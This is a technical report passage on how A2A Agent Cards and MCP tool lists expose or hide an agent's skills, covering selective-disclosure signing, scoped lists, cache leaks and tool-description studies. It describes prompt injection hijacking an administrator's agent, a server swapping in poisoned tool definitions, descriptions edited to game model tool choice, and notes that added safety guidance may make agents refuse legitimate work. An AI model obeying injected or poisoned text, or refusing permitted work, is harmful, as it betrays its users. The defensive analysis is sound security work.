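*Agent Discovery in A2A*, the project's guide, describes three ways to publish a card. The owner can put it at a standard address on the agent's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, where anyone who knows the domain can look for it. The owner can also give it directly to chosen partners or submit it to a registry, which clients search by skill or tag.

A client needs the card before the two agents have any reason to trust each other. It uses the skills to decide whether the agent suits the task. It then needs the login methods and an address. If the card lists several addresses, the client takes the first one whose message format it supports, as an article for the Agentic AI Foundation explains. (MCP's Server Cards likewise describe a server before a client connects.)

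If the owner puts the Agent Card behind a login, newcomers can't read it to learn how to log in. The server can specify the login method when it refuses a request, but newcomers still don't know whether the agent is worth logging in to. Partners who have arranged access in advance don't need a public card, but an owner who wants strangers to find the agent at its own address needs to publish at least a basic one.

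The amount that owners put in public cards varies widely. In September 2026, the directory page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* listed 421 providers with cards, of which 258 followed the A2A 1.0 format. Together they published 2,667 skills. By November, *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026) referred to 934 conformant cards, though the increase may partly come from checking more providers.

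Many of these cards are of little use to an attacker because they reveal little that the public documentation does not. Lane (2026) reports in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* that most of the companies examined up to then had published a card that came from their documentation platform and listed one generic skill.

### The project's warning and its remedies

According to *Agent Discovery in A2A*, Agent Cards can include the addresses of internal or restricted agents and descriptions of sensitive skills. The guide offers three remedies.

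The first is an *extended Agent Card*, a fuller version for clients that have logged in. A setting in the public card indicates that the agent offers one. The client logs in using a method listed in the public card, requests the extended card, and uses it in place of the public one for the rest of the session. The extended card may contain extra skills, usage limits or settings for a particular customer.

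The second remedy restricts access to the card itself by requiring a login or a client certificate, or by accepting requests only from certain network addresses. This suits internal agents, which outsiders don't need to discover.

The third is a registry that returns different cards depending on the caller's identity and permissions. A2A has no standard interface for registries, so whoever runs a registry has to design its rules.

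The project's advice on extended cards is not entirely consistent. The guide recommends them for sensitive information, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* advises against including anything an attacker could exploit after a leak, such as internal service addresses. Owners can follow both by putting sensitive skills in the extended card and leaving internal addresses out. However, every card must contain the agent's own address, so if that address is internal, the owner needs the second remedy.

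A login protects an extended card only if the owner limits who can log in. The specification's sample card accepts Google accounts, which almost anyone can create. After identifying a caller, the server must therefore also check what that caller is allowed to see.

Most of these protections are optional:

| Measure | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Make an Agent Card available | Required |
| Keep credentials and internal implementation details out of the public card | Recommended |
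| Sign the card | Optional |
| Verify a signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Offer an extended card | Optional |
| Authenticate callers who request the extended card | Required |
| Check permissions before returning privileged information | Required |
| Give different callers different extended cards | Optional |
| Keep exploitable details out of the extended card | Recommended |
| Use a registry that answers each caller differently | Suggested in the guide |

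The guide is stricter about access to the card. It requires owners to protect a card that contains sensitive data but lets them choose the method. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, discusses A2A version 1.0.1 and notes that the protocol leaves much of authorisation to implementers.

An extended card does not necessarily protect anything. Vectara, which sells an agent platform, states in its *A2A Protocol* documentation that its extended card is identical to the public one. Google Cloud's developer reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, also includes the extended-card option, but there is no public count of how many agents use it to keep skills private.

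### How a signed card can hide some of its fields

An ordinary A2A signature covers the whole card, so deleting a skill invalidates the signature. To show different callers different signed cards, the owner must sign each version separately.

*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposes a card format called SD-Card, which is signed once and lets the agent reveal some fields and withhold others. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Nandakumar and Jennings argue that attackers can use ordinary cards to list an agent's capabilities and look for ways to break in. MCP-34 raises the same concern, and neither source supports it with an incident or measurement.

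The design uses SD-JWT, a general format for signed data whose parts the holder can reveal separately. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JWTs (SD-JWT)*, developed it at the IETF, which has since published it as RFC 9901. Applied to an Agent Card, it works as follows:

1. The agent registers with a registry and supplies its details and a public key.
2. For each field that the agent may later hide, the registry generates a random string called a *salt*. It combines the salt, the field's name and the field's value into a piece of text called a *disclosure*.
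3. The registry calculates a hash of the disclosure and puts it in the card in place of the field.
4. The registry signs the card and gives it to the agent, which also needs the disclosures.
5. When another agent or service asks for the card, the agent sends the signed card with the disclosures it wants to reveal.
6. The reader checks the registry's signature, calculates the hash of each disclosure, and looks for the same hash in the signed card.

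The calculation in step 3 is:

hash = SHA-256(encode([salt, field name, value]))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the encoding turns the three items into plain characters. A match in step 6 shows that the registry signed exactly this value. The agent can therefore withhold a skill but can't alter one or add an unsigned one.

Many fields have only a few likely values. A list of accepted formats, for example, may contain just plain text. Without a salt, a reader could hash each likely value and see which one matched. A long random salt makes this impractical as long as it stays secret.

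In their examples, however, Nandakumar and Jennings use the same salt for all seven hidden fields. A reader who received any one of those disclosures would learn the salt and could test guesses about the other six. The draft's privacy section calls for a different salt in each disclosure, so this is probably a copying error, but a developer who followed the examples would lose much of the protection. The instructions also wrongly have readers decode the text before hashing it. The registry hashes the encoded text, so every check would fail.

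The agent also signs a short, dated statement addressed to the particular reader, using the private key that matches its registered public key. Readers must reject statements more than five minutes old. These measures stop an impostor from passing off a copied card as its own. A reader can still forward a disclosure to someone else, who can use the registry's signature to confirm that it is genuine.

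### One card and two readers

An invented card shows the effect. Suppose the public library from the earlier example runs an agent with four skills. Two are for everyone and two are for staff. Nandakumar and Jennings hash the whole skills list as one field, so a reader would see either all four skills or none. SD-JWT also allows a separate hash for each item in a list, which this example uses:

```json
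{
  "iss": "https://registry.example",
  "sub": "agent:library-desk",
  "name": "Library Desk",
  "description": "Helps readers find and borrow books.",
  "version": "3.0",
  "url": "https://agent.library.example",
  "skills": [
    { "...": "hash-1" },
    { "...": "hash-2" },
    { "...": "hash-3" },
    { "...": "hash-4" }
  ],
  "_sd": ["hash-5"]
}
```

The labels stand for real hashes, the three dots mark a hidden list item, and `_sd` holds the hashes of other hidden fields. The first two lines identify the registry and the agent. Everyone receives this same signed document, but the agent sends different disclosures with it:

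| Hash | Hidden value | In the public context | In the internal context |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hash-1` | Search the catalogue | Revealed | Revealed |
| `hash-2` | Renew a loan | Revealed | Revealed |
| `hash-3` | Cancel a reader's fines | Hidden | Revealed |
| `hash-4` | Export borrowing records | Hidden | Revealed |
| `hash-5` | The company that runs the agent | Hidden | Revealed |

The public reader can't work out the two staff skills from their hashes but can see that the list has four items. An issuer can disguise the number of items by adding decoy hashes that match nothing. A related proposal, *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), includes decoys, but the sample card by Nandakumar and Jennings has none.

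Hashing the list of skills as a whole also conflicts with the draft's own sample policy, which shows public readers the names of skills without the details, because one hash can't separate the two. The registry could issue a separate card for each context, which the draft allows, but the library could get the same result by signing two ordinary cards.

### What the visible fields reveal

An SD-Card always shows the agent's name, description, version, identifier and public key, and the sample card also shows the agent's address. The sample card hides two skills. Its description mentions route planning and traffic analysis, which nearly reveals one of them, a route optimiser that accounts for traffic, but not the other, drawing custom maps. Guessed descriptions worked nearly as well as real ones in the extraction experiments, so hiding a skill may give little protection if an attacker can guess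 it from the visible description. A vaguer description would reveal less, but could also make client agents less likely to choose the agent.

Two readers who compare their cards can tell that they dealt with the same agent, because the agent's identifier is always visible and must stay the same on every card. This contradicts another claim by Nandakumar and Jennings, that readers in different contexts can't link an agent's cards to each other. Fresh salts change the hashes but not the identifier.

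The sample policy hides too much by hiding login methods from public and internal readers and revealing them only in the "diagnostic" context, which is meant for troubleshooting. A newcomer would have to find out elsewhere how to log in, whereas with A2A's extended cards, the public card provides this information.

Ordinary A2A clients might also reject an SD-Card. Skills and accepted formats are required fields in A2A 1.0, and clients should reject data that lacks required fields. The draft's sample card follows version 0.2.9 of the protocol, and its discovery example uses an old location for the card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the location changed in July 2025, seven months before this version of the draft.

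### Who decides, and how anyone finds a hidden skill

The cryptography proves that a revealed field is genuine, but someone still has to decide who may see it. In the draft, the registry chooses which fields an agent can hide. The agent chooses what to reveal when it presents its card, and the registry can apply its own rules when it answers searches.

In one sample search, the caller asks for the "internal" context and states its own organisation and role, alongside an access token. A registry that accepted these statements without checking them would give the internal view to anyone who asked. To prevent this, the registry can compare them with the token, the same kind of permission check that an extended card needs. The registry also holds every agent's hidden fields, so a break-in there could expose them all.

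Searching by skill creates a harder problem. Suppose a stranger asks the registry for agents that can export borrowing records. If the registry returns the library's agent, it reveals the hidden skill, and the stranger could find other hidden skills by trying more queries. If it leaves the agent out, the stranger can't find it by searching for that skill. Nandakumar and Jennings include a search by skill in the public context but don't explain what should happen when the skill is hidden.

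A search should cover only the fields that the caller may see. Staff could then find the library's export skill, but strangers could not. This suits skills meant for known partners, but a company can't use search to attract new customers to a skill it hides from them. The issue will matter more if agents come to rely on search. The *ARD Specification*, a newer protocol for finding agents and tools, makes search the main method and full listings optional.

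### Status and use of the draft

Nandakumar published the first version of the proposal, *Selective Disclosure for Agent Discovery and Identity Management (SD-Agent)*, in July 2025. Nandakumar and Jennings published another version in February 2026. The IETF's record for that version, last updated on 3 September 2026, lists it as expired and replaced by `draft-nandakumar-agent-sd-card`. The replacement may correct some of the errors. Its name follows the pattern for individual submissions, so an IETF working group does not appear to have adopted it.

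Nandakumar and Jennings name no implementation, and no agent is publicly known to use SD-Cards. Most owners who want to hide skills from strangers can already do so in existing A2A software, with an extended card and a proper permission check. SD-Cards would be more useful to an agent that deals with many organisations, where each organisation wants a registry's proof that the agent's skills are genuine but should see a different selection of them.

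## MCP tool lists that depend on the caller's permissions

MCP's designers, like A2A's, had to decide what a server should publish before a client connects. In 2026 they left tools out of the public document that describes a server, and they confirmed that the live tool list may depend on the caller's permissions. Both decisions affect what strangers learn, but the published reasons have more to do with how clients fetch and store lists than with attackers.

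### Why Server Cards leave tools out

Specification Enhancement Proposal 1649 (SEP-1649), a proposed change to MCP, described a *Server Card*, a document that tells clients about a server before they connect. *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* (Serra, 2026), which presents a competing design, reports that the proposed card had a `tools` field. Because a card is a static file, every reader would have seen the same tools, whatever their permissions.

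SEP-2127, the successor to SEP-1649, leaves tools out of the server card. The card contains the server's name, version, description and web addresses, and the protocol versions it supports. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)*, which describes the design before its approval, cards "intentionally omit" tools, and clients get them from the live list. The proposal's champion, dsp-ant (2026), also calls the omission deliberate in *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)*.

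The Model Context Protocol project's index now lists SEP-2127 as Final. *MCP server card*, a guide from the website-testing company Lumar, gives the date as 6 October 2026. The final version still appears to omit tools from the card. Lumar's sample of a valid card has a name, a description, a version and an address but no tools, and Lumar's tests of tool definitions use the server's live list.

The only reason the experimental version's documentation gives for the omission is that tools belong in the live list; it does not cite security. This makes practical sense, because a static card would be out of date whenever the owner changed a tool and could not be right for all callers if their permissions differed. Security does affect what else may go in a card. Lumar flags any card that contains a credential or an internal network address, and bases both checks on the extension's document about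 discovery and security.

Leaving tools out of the card protects an owner only if the server also hides the live list from strangers. If the server answers anyone, an attacker who has read the card can get the list with one more request. The card may even help the attacker by giving the server's address and describing its purpose.

Owners can also publish their tools anyway. Aptos Labs, a blockchain company, has a public card that cites both proposals and lists tools for opening pages in its blockchain explorer, such as account pages. These tools reveal little because the pages are public. But the card's metadata shows that software generated it from a source file, and the same process on a private system could publish tools that nobody had reviewed.

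A tools field could still return to Server Cards. They are an optional extension to MCP and have been in Beta since 27 October, according to Lumar. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, the maintainers of a Beta extension can add optional fields without the core maintainers' approval.

### Serra's optional previews

Serra submitted the competing design to the IETF as an individual in March 2026, and the draft was due to expire on 25 September. The design lets a server's owner publish a *manifest*, a file that describes the server, at a standard address on the owner's domain. The manifest can include previews of the server's tools. Each preview must have the tool's name, should have a description, and may have the full input schema. Serra wants crawlers and clients to use the manifest to index servers, screen them for security problems and filter them before connecting.

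The owner can withhold all the tools by writing "dynamic" in place of the previews, so clients have to ask the server. Serra also lets owners leave out sensitive descriptions and mark them as "dynamic", but the format defines this marking only for the whole list, not for a single tool. An owner who wants to advertise five tools and hide a sixth can omit the sixth, because clients must treat the previews as advisory and rely on the live list.

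Serra's manifest can reveal sensitive information even without previews. It has a field for the server's security class, and for servers in the "regulated" class it must also list the jurisdiction and the rules the server follows, such as HIPAA, the American law on health records. Honest clients need this information to handle the data properly, but an attacker could use it to find servers that probably hold medical records. The draft also lets owners announce a server in the domain name system, so that a crawler can check a domain with a single small message. The internet scans described earlier would then require much less work for everyone, including attackers.

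SEP-2127 is the safer default because an owner who doesn't think about it publishes no tools. Serra's design gives more control to owners who want to advertise to clients that have not yet connected. It suits a shop whose product search is meant for the public. However, the owner has to decide which tools are sensitive, and the list of previews may grow as developers add tools.

### What the July 2026 rule allows

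The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 sets three conditions on the live tool list:

- It must not differ from one connection to another.
- It must not change as a side effect of the caller's other requests.
- It may depend on the authorization that the caller presents with the request.

The third condition permits tool lists that depend on the caller's authorization. Authorization here usually means an *access token*, a piece of data that a client receives after a user logs in and then sends with every request. The token carries *scopes*, which are named permissions such as `files:read`.

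The first two conditions exist mainly to make caching possible. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, explains that a client could not safely reuse a tool list under the earlier protocol, because the server might give a different list in the next session. If an agent split its work among 20 subagents that each used the same five servers, they would have to request 100 lists. If the lists don't depend on the session, the main agent can request five and share them.

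Alexander still allows lists to vary by authorization because the client sends its credentials with every request, so the server can choose the right list without storing anything about the connection. This also suits owners who want to hide tools, although Alexander's argument is not about security.

The rule does end one way of hiding tools. A database server could previously list only a connection tool, then add tools for running queries and listing tables once the caller had used it. Now the server has to list all three from the start. The query tool instead requires an identifier that the connection tool returns, so it fails for a caller who has not connected. A stranger who can read the list therefore learns about the query tool slightly earlier, but this is a small loss because the stranger could already have revealed it by calling the connection tool.

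A malicious server can ignore the rule. The Deadbugz server violated the second condition by switching to poisoned definitions after a client's first three tool calls. A client could not easily prove this violation, because a list may also change for legitimate reasons, such as a new release.

### Login is still optional

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional for MCP servers, so an owner can follow the current specification and still give the full tool list to anyone. Readers can easily miss that it is optional because the rules for servers that do support it are long and strict. Hyrax (2026), for example, reports that OAuth has been mandatory for MCP servers on the web since November 2025, which conflicts with the July text of *Authorization*.

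When a server requires a login, it responds to a request without a token with HTTP error 401. The response includes the location of the login details and should also list the scopes the client needs. The client sends the user to log in, receives a token and repeats the request. If the token is valid but lacks a required scope, the server should respond with error 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to approve the extra permission, a process the specification calls *step-up authorization*.

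These messages can reveal part of what a scoped list hides. A server must publish a metadata document for clients that want to log in, and the document may list the supported scopes. A stranger who sees a scope called `records:export` would learn that the server can export records, even if their tool list omits the export tool. Under the specification, this field is meant for the minimum scopes needed for basic use, so owners can leave out administrative ones.

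### Six tools and three callers

Suppose the public library from the earlier examples runs an MCP server with six tools. Anyone can search the catalogue and check the opening hours. A reader who logs in gets a read-only token for viewing their own loans and fines. An administrator can also cancel fines and export everyone's borrowing records.

| Tool | Scope required | Anonymous caller | Read-only user | Administrator |
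|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_catalogue` | None | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| `get_opening_hours` | None | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| `view_loans` | `loans:read` | Hidden | Listed | Listed |
| `view_fines` | `fines:read` | Hidden | Listed | Listed |
| `cancel_fine` | `fines:write` | Hidden | Hidden | Listed |
| `export_borrowing_records` | `records:export` | Hidden | Hidden | Listed |

All three callers send the same request, and the server handles it as follows:

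1. It looks for an access token. If there is none, it treats the caller as anonymous.
2. If there is a token, it checks that the token is valid and that the login service issued it for this server. If either check fails, it returns a 401 error.
3. It reads the token's scopes and removes every tool that requires a scope the caller lacks.
4. It returns the remaining tools and marks the response as private, so that nobody stores it for other callers.

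The anonymous caller receives two tool definitions, the reader four and the administrator six. A stranger scanning the internet would learn that the library has a searchable catalogue, which is not sensitive, but not that the server can also export borrowing records. If an administrator's token has expired, the server returns an error instead of the two public tools, so the client can detect that it needs to log in again.

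As with A2A's extended cards, the protection depends on who can log in. If anyone can sign up as a reader, an attacker can see four tools, but not the two administrative ones, which could do the most damage.

A drawback of the short public list is that the client gets no sign that a login would reveal more tools, because the anonymous request succeeds. The library could mention the login in its documentation or in the description of a public tool.

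### How a cache can leak a private list

Since July, every response to a list request has had to include two caching fields. `ttlMs` gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` states who may share a stored copy. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows any client, or any shared gateway that passes requests from many clients to servers, to give a "public" response to any user. Clients and gateways may reuse a "private" response only for the same authorization.

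Suppose the library's server builds the right list for each caller but marks every list as public, with a lifetime of five minutes. An administrator requests the list through a gateway, which stores all six definitions. Two minutes later, a reader makes the same request through the same gateway. The gateway returns its stored copy, and the reader sees the tools for cancelling fines and exporting records. The library's server never receives the second request, so its logs contain nothing unusual.

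The specification warns that this can happen even if the server requires a login. Conversely, if an anonymous caller makes the first request, the administrator may receive the two public tools without the other four. The library should therefore mark even its anonymous list as private, although nothing in it is secret.

This label matters more than it would have under the old protocol. Alexander notes that some gateway developers used to keep a separate cache for each session because they couldn't tell whether lists differed between sessions. This also kept different users' lists apart. Now that sessions are gone, a gateway has to rely on the server's label.

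The official Python and PHP software marks results as private with a lifetime of zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* and *Caching*, respectively. A leak therefore usually requires a developer to change the setting, but they might well do so by copying an example. The PHP documentation's example marks tool lists as public for an hour, next to a warning to do this only for results that are the same for every caller. The specification's sample tool list is also marked public.

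A leaked list shows the reader descriptions of administrative tools. If the server checks permissions when someone calls a tool, the reader still can't use the administrative ones. If the server instead relies on readers not knowing that these tools exist, the same caching mistake lets a reader cancel fines.

### Checking permission on every call

A scoped list cannot replace permission checks on tool calls, because callers can also guess a tool's name, find it in public code, receive it from a badly configured cache, or remember it from when they had more access. A private list can also become outdated. If the library removes an administrator's rights, their client may keep showing all six tools until the stored copy expires.

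*feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes adding this check to the official software. The developer would declare which scopes each tool requires. Before a tool runs, the software would compare those scopes with the caller's token and return a 403 error if the token lacks any of them. A server could also build its scoped list from the same declarations, so that the list and the checks would always agree.

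However, if a reader guesses the name of a hidden tool, such as `cancel_fine`, a 403 error confirms that the tool exists and shows which scope it requires. The server could instead return the error it gives for nonexistent tools, but then an administrator using a limited token would never be asked to approve the extra permission.

Scoped lists create a similar problem for step-up authorization. A model can only choose tools from the list it receives, so it will not try to call a hidden one, and the user will not be asked for more permission. Alexander allows lists to vary by the caller's identity as well as by scope, which could solve this problem. The library could show `cancel_fine` to all staff, even those whose current token doesn't cover it, and hide it from readers, who could never get permission.

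Permission to use a tool is also different from permission to see particular data. Every reader may call `view_loans`, but a reader who supplies someone else's card number should get an error. The tool list cannot enforce this because both calls use the same tool. The Agentic AI Foundation advises owners to check on every call whether the data belongs to the caller, rather than rely on the agent to behave well.

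The same applies to the identifiers that replaced sessions. A shopping server, for example, may return an identifier for a basket, which the model includes in later calls. Alexander warns that these identifiers will end up in chat logs and in the instructions that agents give each other. A server with logins should therefore check that the caller is allowed to use the basket, even if the identifier is correct.

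### When an attacker hijacks an authorized agent

A scoped tool list, like a login, does not protect an authorized user whose agent reads hostile text. If a prompt injection on a web page hijacks the library administrator's agent, the agent's call to export the borrowing records will pass every permission check, because the administrator is allowed to export them.

The list can help if the agent has fewer permissions than its user. If the administrator starts with a read-only token, a hijacked agent can't find the export tool in its list or use it. Under the specification, clients should request only the scopes they need and ask for more when a task requires them.

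This protection weakens as the administrator works. When a client asks for an extra scope, it should also request the ones it had before, to keep access it still needs. Permissions therefore accumulate. After the administrator lets the agent cancel one fine, the agent may still be able to cancel others while it reads the next web page. Short-lived tokens or a separate agent for administrative work would limit the risk.

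GitHub separates the two kinds of work more firmly in its system for automated agents. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that GitHub runs the MCP server there in read-only mode and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions. A gateway also controls which tools each agent can see. These limits depend on the agent's task instead of its user's permissions, so they still help when the user is an administrator.

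### How many servers scope their lists

The surveys of exposed servers give little idea of how common scoped lists are. A scanner without an account gets only the anonymous list, which doesn't show whether logged-in users get more. Some of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found without authentication could, like the library's, return a short list to anonymous callers. Servers that do require authentication may give every logged-in user the same full list. Researchers would need several accounts with different permissions on each server to measure scoping directly.

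Indirect evidence suggests that few MCP servers scope their tool lists to the caller's permissions. Hyrax cites a survey by the security company Astrix in which only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth, the usual source of scopes. Zhou and colleagues found 30% in May 2026, but the two surveys probably covered different kinds of server. A server also has to know which permission each tool requires, and more than half of the tools Zang and colleagues examined had no such permissions.

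The work involved may explain this. In its announcement of the July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that developers spend more of their integration time on authorization than on anything else. A server's owner needs permission checks whether or not the tool list is filtered, and once the server has logins and permissions for each tool, filtering the list takes little extra code.

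## What shorter tool lists and descriptions cost and protect

Scoped lists hide tools that a caller has no permission to use. People who run servers and agents can also show permitted callers fewer tools or write less about each one. Showing fewer tools saves money and sometimes makes the agent more accurate. Shortening descriptions is riskier, because some of the text helps the model call a tool correctly and some can keep it from making a dangerous call.

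### The cost of a long tool list

Agent programs normally send every tool definition to the model with each request, and providers charge for this text by the token, a fragment of a word. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (Anthropic, November 2025) gives an example in which the definitions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analysed 399 pieces of developer feedback on MCP and found complaints that tools failed because their descriptions were too long.

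Long tool lists also cause mistakes. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell as the number of tools grew or as researchers added similar ones. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names.

### Gateways and allow-lists

The operator of a gateway between agents and MCP servers can set an *allow-list* of the tools each agent may see. The gateway removes all other tools from the servers' tool lists before they reach the model. As in GitHub's system, the choice of tools can depend on the agent's job as well as its user's permissions.

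Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, reports GitHub's measurements of its own automated workflows. A GitHub server with 40 tools added 10 to 15 kilobytes of definitions to every model request. Removing the unused tools saved 8 to 12 kilobytes without changing the agents' behaviour. In one workflow that only had to scan changes to local files, the agent called a repository search tool 342 times in a single run, 58% of all its tool calls.

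A shorter tool list limits what a hijacked agent can do and which definitions it can reveal. It also protects against tool poisoning if the gateway removes the poisoned definition before the model reads it.

Like a server with a scoped list, the gateway must refuse calls to the tools it hides. Strangers who can reach the server directly can bypass the gateway and request the full list.

### On-demand tool search

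Instead of removing tools, a developer can let the model look them up when it needs them. Anthropic's version works as follows:

1. The developer submits all the tool definitions but marks most of them as deferred.
2. The model starts with a search tool and the definitions of a few frequently used tools.
3. When the model needs something else, it searches the names and descriptions of the deferred tools.
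4. The system adds the full definitions of the matching tools, usually three to five, to the text the model can read.

OpenAI added a similar feature to its GPT-5.4 model in March 2026 and tested it on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a search that matches requests to tools by meaning. Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, tested Anthropic's search on a much larger collection.

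| Test | Tools available | Reduction in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | A large library | 85% in its example | Rose from 49% to 74% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | A large library | 85% in its example | Rose from 79.5% to 88.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 36 servers | 47% of all tokens used | Unchanged |
| *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* | 121 | Over 99% of tokens for definitions | Search found the right tool 92.1% of the time when it returned one |
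| Arcade | About 4,000 | Not given | Search found the right tool about 60% of the time |

Opus 4 gained 25 points from tool search, Opus 4.5 gained less than nine, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing. The tests differed, but newer models may handle long tool lists better. If so, the main benefit of tool search is now lower cost.

The last two rows of the table measure only the search. A model can't choose the right tool if the search doesn't return it. In Arcade's test, the search failed to find the Gmail tool for sending email when the request was to send an email. Arcade has a commercial interest in the result, but a collection of 4,000 tools probably also contains many that are hard to tell apart.

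Anyone who can use on-demand search can still find the tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code's model can search by keyword or request a tool by its exact name. GPT-5.4 also receives a short list of all available tools. A hijacked agent can therefore search for a tool that sends data out, and a person questioning the agent can ask it to search. The server's own list is unaffected because the deferral happens on the agent's side.

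Search may offer some protection against tool poisoning, because a deferred description reaches the model only if a search returns it. But an attacker could write the description to match common searches. None of these tests measured the effect on attacks.

### What models lose when descriptions are shorter

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) compared short and long descriptions in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* They gave five models from 2026 a choice of tools that did the same job, such as sending an email, and changed one part of a tool's definition at a time. A short description stated only what the tool did, while a longer one also explained its inputs or results. The models clearly preferred the longer description in 21 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and never clearly preferred the shorter one.

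The input schema had an even larger effect. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's `to` input to `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1% to 10% of the time. The new name probably suggested an account number instead of an email address. Renaming the input to `receiver` had much less effect, and so did `recipient_id` when both tools included the same explanation of the input. Vague input names meant to confuse strangers may therefore also confuse the model, unless a description explains them.

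Leaving out an input can also make models choose a tool less often. In another test, only one of two email tools could copy in a second recipient. When the request required this, all five models chose that tool every time.

Tool names mattered much less, with a clear effect in only six of 29 measurable cases. But the models in these tests could read every definition. With on-demand search, a vague name could keep the model from finding the tool. Anthropic recommends `search_customer_orders` over `query_db_orders`. The recommended name also reveals slightly less about the system because it doesn't mention a database.

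These preferences matter most in a marketplace, where a seller who shortens a description may lose customers to a rival. Like Sneh and colleagues with *ToolTweak*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that editing a description could greatly increase how often models used a tool. A company whose private server has only one tool for each job doesn't face this competition, but it needs to know whether the agent still finishes its work with shorter descriptions.

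Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, tested fuller descriptions that covered a tool's purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, inputs and examples. Across four models, the share of tasks completed rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but it fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject area.

The agents also took a median of 67% more steps, which would make them slower and more expensive. This figure is less certain because, for three of the four models, the researchers compared their own runs with results from an earlier study. They ran both versions themselves only for the fourth, Qwen3-Next. It used descriptions that left out the examples and the explanations of inputs to save space, and its task completion rate rose by 5.6 points while it took about a quarter fewer steps.

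Hasan and colleagues then removed parts of the fuller descriptions in five settings:

| Setting | Full description | Without examples | Purpose and guidelines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-4.1 | 57.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Finding locations, GPT-4.1 | 31.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Managing code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 18.2% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | 21.1% | 21.1% | 15.8% |
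| Web search, GLM-4.5 | 18.2% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

The percentages are shares of tasks completed. The five settings had only 192 tasks in total, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. No version was best in every setting, so an owner who wants to shorten descriptions should test the shorter text on the agent's real tasks.

Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference, but Anthropic reports that sample calls raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in an internal test of tools with complicated inputs. Both results can be right, since examples should help most when the schema leaves the format unclear. Anthropic recommends using realistic values in examples, such as plausible prices, but these values don't have to come from the owner's records.

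### Descriptions that warn the model

Longer descriptions can also protect a server. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, from July 2026, tests this on legitimate servers that don't check their inputs properly. The researchers collected 1,856 tool definitions from 100 servers and found security guidance in only 7.00% of the tool descriptions. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function.

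One flawed tool had the description "Convert a webpage to markdown". Its code checked that the caller supplied a web address but didn't check where the address led, so an attacker could use the agent to fetch private pages from the server's own network. The developers later added checks, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around them. On average, fixes for flaws in MCP servers took developers 37 days and changed 204 lines of code.

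The researchers' system, SpellSmith, works without changing the server. It uses a tool's name, description and input schema to estimate what could go wrong, then adds four kinds of information to the description:

- the sensitive operation the tool can perform
- the inputs that might carry hostile text
- the types of flaw that might be present
- rules for when the model should refuse or check a call

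SpellSmith also has a *reflection* step, in which the model reconsiders a call before the program runs it. The researchers tested both parts on a GPT-4o agent, using 792 malicious requests based on real flaws.

| Text added to the description | Successful attacks without reflection | Successful attacks with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
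| A warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's guidance | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The added text alone cut successful attacks by almost 90%, which is direct evidence that adding text can make an agent safer. Reflection alone reduced them even more, and the fewest attacks succeeded when both were used.

A warning about the wrong type of flaw worked nearly as well as one about the right type. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model generally more cautious. If so, an owner could get most of the protection without publishing an accurate list of the server's likely weaknesses.

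The researchers report no test on harmless requests, so the guidance may also make agents refuse legitimate work. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones might resist more of these attacks without the guidance. The flaws also remain in the servers' code, and the guidance doesn't protect an open server from a stranger who calls it directly, without going through the model. Removing a dangerous feature protects against direct calls too, and developers did this in three of the 41 repairs the researchers examined.

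### Giving the model more text than strangers

SpellSmith's guidance would also be useful to an attacker, since it names a tool's sensitive operation, its risky inputs and its likely flaws. But a company can keep the guidance out of the public list by adding it on its own side, after its client has received the server's definitions. Hasan and colleagues built a program that replaces descriptions in this way without changing the server's code. The model then reads a longer description than the one strangers get from the server.

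This protects only the company's own agents. A server's owner who wants to protect every customer's agent has to publish some guidance, but can state a rule without explaining the weakness behind it. For the web-page tool, the description could be:

```json
{
  "description": "Converts a public web page to Markdown. Do not use for addresses on local or private networks."
}
```

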